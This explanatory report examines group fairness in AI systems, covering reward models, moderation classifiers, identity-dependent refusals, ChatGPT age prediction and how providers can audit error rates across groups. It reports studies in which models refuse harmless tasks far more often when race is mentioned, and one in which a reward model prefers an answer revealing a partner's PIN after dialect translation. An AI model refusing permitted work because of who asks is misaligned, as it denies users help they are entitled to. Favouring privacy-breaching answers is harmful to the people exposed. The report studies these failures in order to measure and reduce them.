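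The PAFO method first trains a reward model on everyone, then makes a specialist copy for each minority group, and finally trains a single model to reproduce the right specialist's judgements for each user. This raised accuracy for the minority to 74% and left the majority's at 79%. Giving the minority's examples more weight raised the minority's accuracy to 73% but lowered the majority's to 76%. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) also avoids extra weights, and instead scores each answer relative to the rewards typical of its own preference group.

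These methods depend on grouping people sensibly. PAFO groups people with similar tastes, so its results do not show that it would help, for example, blind users or speakers of a particular dialect. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that people's preferences change and that it is not always clear who belongs to which group. Very small groups provide too little data to learn from, and large ones can hide differences among their members.

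A company also has to test the result within each group, because errors for different groups can cancel out in the overall average. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other 20% do. A model that swaps the two percentages still correctly predicts that 50% of all people prefer A, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

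### Dialect in reward models

Reward models can also misjudge answers because of the dialect they are written in. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American English. They took 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated them into the dialect using software rules that its speakers had checked. All 17 models picked the better answer less often after the translation, by 4 percentage points on average. For 12 of them, the drop was too large to put down to chance.

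Some of the mistakes were serious. When a prompt in mainstream English asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored the refusal higher than the answer that revealed the PIN. After translation, it scored the answer with the PIN higher.

The reward models also gave higher scores to answers in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American English. This could reflect prejudice against the dialect, but training an assistant to answer in mainstream English may not harm users. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot less desirable if it used the dialect.

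The software translations may exaggerate the bias. On 2,365 pairs of texts that people wrote or translated, six of the models preferred mainstream English, nine preferred African American English and two had no clear preference. Most of these texts were social media posts, which are less like an assistant's answers. The 4-point drop in accuracy was measured only on software translations, so it needs confirming with requests and answers written by speakers of the dialect.

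### Thumbs instead of stars

Changing the rating scale can sometimes reduce bias. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Sora Jun and colleagues examined a home services platform that replaced five-star ratings with thumbs-up and thumbs-down without telling customers in advance. The data covered 100,759 jobs in the United States and Canada, according to Rice Business' *Thumbs Up*. Under the five-star system, white workers averaged 4.79 stars and non-white workers averaged 4.72. Ratings affected pay, and non-white workers earned 91 cents for every dollar white workers earned. After the change, the researchers no longer found a racial gap in ratings or income.

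*A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* suggests that five-star scales leave room for slight prejudice. A customer who is happy with a repair can still give four stars instead of five, while a thumbs up or down records only whether the work was good or bad. In online experiments, some people kept the five stars but were told to consider only whether the work was good or bad. Those with racist beliefs then rated non-white workers more favourably than similar people who were not given the instructions, so the wording of the question may matter as well as the rating scale. The study covered only male workers, and the researchers want others to repeat it.

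The finding may not carry over to AI assistants, because customers on the platform were rating people. An assistant has no race, and its ratings may instead disadvantage the users who give them. Thumbs ratings would not help the smaller group in the example of styles X and Y, because its members were already choosing between approval and disapproval. They could even hurt the low-income students, because stars might have shown how strongly those students felt about the grant.

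The study is more relevant to the employees who review flagged users. A reviewer who has to decide whether a message threatens a real person has less room for prejudice than one who scores its "toxicity" from 1 to 10. A provider could test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same cases but different forms.

### Moderation across dialects and languages

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) describes a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, which found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The people who had labelled the training data were part of the cause. Labellers were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

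More recent tests still find such gaps. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested toxic-bert, a widely used open model, and found that its toxicity scores were on average 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English. That ratio does not show how many people a moderation system would wrongly flag. If the average scores were 0.09 and 0.05, for example, and the system flagged only messages above 0.5, it might flag nobody in either group.

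Sabadin and colleagues measured errors directly in five open moderation systems and 11 languages. They used two kinds of test message. Some were harmless but looked like hate speech, for example because they quoted an insult in order to condemn it. Others were hateful but contained no slurs or swear words. Three of the systems were guard models, which are language models trained to judge whether text is safe. These are the results for two of them in four of the languages:

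| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless messages flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hateful messages missed | PolyGuard: harmless messages flagged | PolyGuard: hateful messages missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both models flagged the smallest share of harmless messages in Hindi, but they also missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. Someone who checked only for false alarms would conclude that Hindi speakers got the best treatment. An audit therefore has to measure both kinds of error in every language.

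Better models may widen the gap between languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often each system ranked a random hateful message above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The average across nine languages rose from 0.65 for a small guard model to 0.81 for each of the two larger ones. In Hindi the score stayed at 0.54, and in Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59. A company that reported only the average would show a large improvement, even though Hindi and Arabic speakers got little or none of it.

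The test messages were unusually hard, so the error rates on everyday traffic should be much lower. The guard models are designed to judge requests to an assistant, not hate speech, and they might do better on Hindi written in its own script. Two of the three researchers work for Tuteliq, a company that builds safety systems, but they ran the tests on public data with openly available models.

Specialised guard models can be worse than general-purpose language models at judging safety in languages with little training data. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that they did worse in African languages because they refused too much or missed harm.

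Classifiers can also flag a text because it names a group. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 with more than 5 million queries. On one partly artificial dataset, Google's service received 200 toxic and 200 harmless texts that mentioned Jewish people. It flagged 385 of the 400, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the harmless ones. Across the services, harmless texts about Black and LGBTQIA+ people were especially likely to be flagged, while hatred towards disabled people often went undetected.

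The study sorted texts by the people they mentioned, not by who wrote them. But Jewish users are probably more likely than most to ask an assistant about antisemitism or a synagogue, and so to have such a classifier wrongly flag them. The companies may have improved their services since 2024, so anyone who uses one today should repeat the test.

### Refusals that depend on who is asking

Users can also get different answers because of what they say about themselves. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) collected more than 24,000 responses on sensitive subjects such as race and religion from two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B. Some prompts began by stating that the user was a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others did not state an identity but had the instruction written in African American or Singaporean English.

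The models refused more often when a user said he was Black. When the instruction was in dialect, they hardly ever refused. Their answers to these instructions were slightly closer to the reference text but more negative about sensitive topics.

Haq and Saldías think safety training has made the models react more to words such as "Black" than to the request. That is plausible, but the dialect prompts were also much more casual than the standard ones. Separating the effects of dialect and tone would require comparing the dialect prompts with equally casual prompts in standard English. The dialect also appeared in only one line, which the researchers drafted with help from a language model, so native speakers' own messages might produce different results.

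Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, found that the choice of model can affect refusals much more than the assigned identity does. They had 16 open models each adopt one of 15 identities and do harmless tasks, such as rating how offensive a text was. On that task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the much newer Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1%. Newer models did not always refuse less often, since Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma models.

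Averaged over the tasks and models, the refusal rate was 14.7% when the model was given the identity of a Black person, 12.3% for a white person and 4.2% for an able-bodied person. The small difference between the first two suggests that many models were reacting to any mention of race. Because the identity was the model's and not the user's, the figures do not show how often the models would refuse a Black user.

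Companies may overlook traits that affect refusals. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that an earlier version of ChatGPT refused self-described fans of the Los Angeles Chargers, an American football team, more often than fans of any other team. ChatGPT also treated fans of the Dallas Cowboys, who tend to be conservative, much like users who said they were conservative. An audit that covered only race, sex and religion would have missed these patterns.

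### Adults mistaken for teenagers

Some providers now estimate users' ages themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced in January that ChatGPT would estimate whether an account probably belonged to someone under 18 and, if so, apply extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warns that predictions can change, so ChatGPT may move an adult into the teenage version after months of ordinary use. The account stays active, and the user gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

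Adults soon complained that ChatGPT had misclassified them as teenagers. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, they can correct the mistake through Persona, which also verifies identities for Anthropic, but may have to submit an official ID or a selfie video. There seems to be no public figure for how often ChatGPT misclassifies adults, overall or in particular groups. If its predictions depend partly on what people talk about, teachers who discuss homework with it might be misclassified more often than accountants.

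Even if error rates were equal across groups, some groups could be harmed more, because adults who cannot prove who they are, or are afraid to, may be stuck with the teenage version. OpenAI should therefore measure both how many adults it misjudges in each group and how many of them get their full access back.

### An audit of two groups

Suppose a provider has 1 million accounts in two groups, and 0.1% of the accounts in each are abusive. Its classifier catches 90% of the abusers in both, but its false-positive rate is 1% in the larger group and 2% in the smaller (all figures are invented):

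| | Larger group | Smaller group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Abusive accounts | 900 | 100 |
| Abusive accounts flagged | 810 | 90 |
| Innocent accounts flagged | 8,991 | 1,998 |
| Wrongful flags per innocent user | 1 in 100 | 1 in 50 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 4.3% |

An innocent member of the smaller group is twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of the larger group, but this is clear only when the false-positive rate is calculated separately for each group. The overall rate of 1.1% hides the difference. The raw counts are even more misleading, because the larger group receives 82% of the wrongful flags.

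Precision is also lower in the smaller group. If the provider warned every flagged user, about 96% of the warnings in the smaller group would go to innocent people, compared with 92% in the larger group.

### Why two kinds of fairness can conflict

In the example, the provider could equalise precision by bringing the smaller group's false-positive rate down to 1%, provided that the detection rate stayed the same. This works because abuse is equally common in both groups. If it is more common in one, the provider generally cannot have both equal error rates and equal precision. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a version of this result in 2016, and Chouldechova proved another in 2017. It follows from the definition of precision:

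precision / (1 − precision) = base rate / (1 − base rate) × detection rate / false-positive rate

If two groups have the same detection rate and the same false-positive rate, the last part of the formula is the same for both. Their precision can then be equal only if their base rates are equal too. A perfect classifier is an exception because it flags no innocent people.

Suppose that 0.2% of the smaller group is abusive, compared with 0.1% of the larger group, and that the classifier has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate in both. Precision is then 8.3% in the larger group and 15.3% in the smaller. The provider could raise the larger group's precision to 15.3% by cutting its false-positive rate to 0.5%. But innocent people in the smaller group would then be flagged at twice the rate of those in the larger one.

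When a flag leads to a punishment, equal false-positive rates seem the better aim. Innocent users should not face a greater risk of a ban because other members of their group break the rules more often. Precision still matters for deciding what a flag justifies, since a provider should not ban anybody on a flag that is wrong 85% of the time.

A provider should also be sceptical of claims that one group is more abusive. If a classifier flags a dialect too often and reviewers tend to agree with it, the provider's records will show more abuse among speakers of that dialect. The provider could then use its own mistakes to justify watching those speakers more closely.

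To equalise the false-alarm rates, it is better to retrain the classifier on more harmless and harmful examples from the group with more false alarms, so that it learns to tell them apart. Setting a higher threshold for that group is quicker, but it lets more of the group's abusers through. Sabadin and colleagues warn that lowering a system's sensitivity to a dialect also reduces protection for the people who speak it.

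### How to run an audit

The provider should choose the groups and outcomes before it looks at the results, or it may report only the comparisons that make it look good. It can begin with people whom moderation systems have often misjudged. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) lists Black people, trans people, people with mental illness and sex workers. An international service should also compare users by language. The outcomes should include refusals, flags, limits, bans and successful appeals, because the review that follows a flag can be unfair even when the classifier is fair.

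The easiest test uses matched messages. Native speakers write the same harmless and harmful requests in each language or dialect, and the provider compares how its system handles them. The provider can also keep a request the same and change only what the user says about themselves. Both versions isolate the effect of the wording and need no data about real users. But they cannot show how often real users write such messages, or whether account signals such as shared addresses affect some groups more than others.

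The provider needs real accounts to study those effects. It can audit a random sample of flags from each group, much as it would audit bans. If reviewers found that 383 of 400 flagged accounts in the smaller group were innocent, about 2,000 of the group's 2,088 flags would be wrongful. Dividing that number by the group's 99,900 innocent accounts gives the false-positive rate of 2%.

The reviewers should know which dialect a user writes in, because Sap and colleagues found that labellers judged text in African American English less harshly when they knew it was in that dialect. Reviewers who speak the dialect would be better still.

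Small samples can produce gaps in error rates between groups by luck. With ten groups, 100 test messages in each and a true error rate of 10% in every group, Sabadin and colleagues calculate that the highest and lowest measured error rates will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average. With 400 messages in each group, the expected gap is still 4.6 points. To check whether a gap is larger than luck would produce, the provider can shuffle the results among the groups thousands of times and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the observed one.

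The sample size needed depends on how rare the error is. If the usual error rate is 10%, about 200 messages per group are enough to detect a group whose rate is 10 percentage points higher, and about 800 are enough to detect a 5-point difference. By the A/B test formula given earlier, distinguishing a false-positive rate of 1% from 2% takes about 2,300 innocent accounts per group, and distinguishing a wrongful ban rate of 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500.

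The same approach works for ratings. The company should compare approval, response rates and the reward model's accuracy across groups. It should also check how many of each group's ratings its filters remove, because a filter for unreliable raters can discard honest minority opinions. Anthropic and Google separate ratings from accounts, so they would first have to attach a broad label to each rating, such as the language of the conversation.

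### Auditing without a file of sensitive traits

Most providers do not know their users' race, religion or sexuality, and many users would be alarmed if they did. Providers can instead infer a trait, for example by running a dialect detector over messages and keeping only the totals, but the detector's mistakes make bias look smaller than it is.

Suppose a detector sorts 90% of each group in the audit example correctly. It would assign 90,000 real members and 90,000 people from the larger group to the smaller group, and the combined false-positive rate for those accounts would be 1.5%. The rate among the other accounts would be 1.01%, so the real gap between 1% and 2% would appear only about half as large. The provider could correct for this if it knew the detector's error rates and if the detector's mistakes were unrelated to the flags. Inferring race is also intrusive, since nobody has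 agreed to let a company guess theirs.

A voluntary survey is more respectful. The provider could invite a random sample of users, and a separate sample of flagged and banned ones, to describe themselves to an independent organisation. The organisation would use temporary codes to match the answers to flags, report only the rates for each group and then delete the individual records. It should leave out very small groups, because a figure about three people can reveal something about each of them. The main weakness is that the people with the most reason to distrust the provider may not answer.

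The case for collecting data on sensitive traits is that a provider cannot find some kinds of bias without it. A system that ignores race still disadvantages Black users if it penalises a dialect that mostly Black people speak. A user who suspects discrimination cannot prove it alone, because one wrongful flag does not show whether the false-positive rate for their group is 1% or 2%.

The argument against collecting this data is that it could do more harm than the bias. A thief, a dishonest employee or a government could use a list of gay or Muslim users to persecute them. Conversations with an assistant are often very personal, so linking them to such a list would make it even more dangerous. Some of the people an audit is meant to protect would probably stop using the service.

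If 2,300 innocent accounts per group are enough to reveal a doubled false-positive rate, providers have little reason to record the race or religion of a million users. They should start with matched messages, which expose nobody, and then run a voluntary survey with a deadline for deleting the answers. Rare outcomes such as bans need larger samples, and a survey may never collect enough answers from very small groups. For those groups, providers could have specialists who know the community review every ban that a member brings to them.
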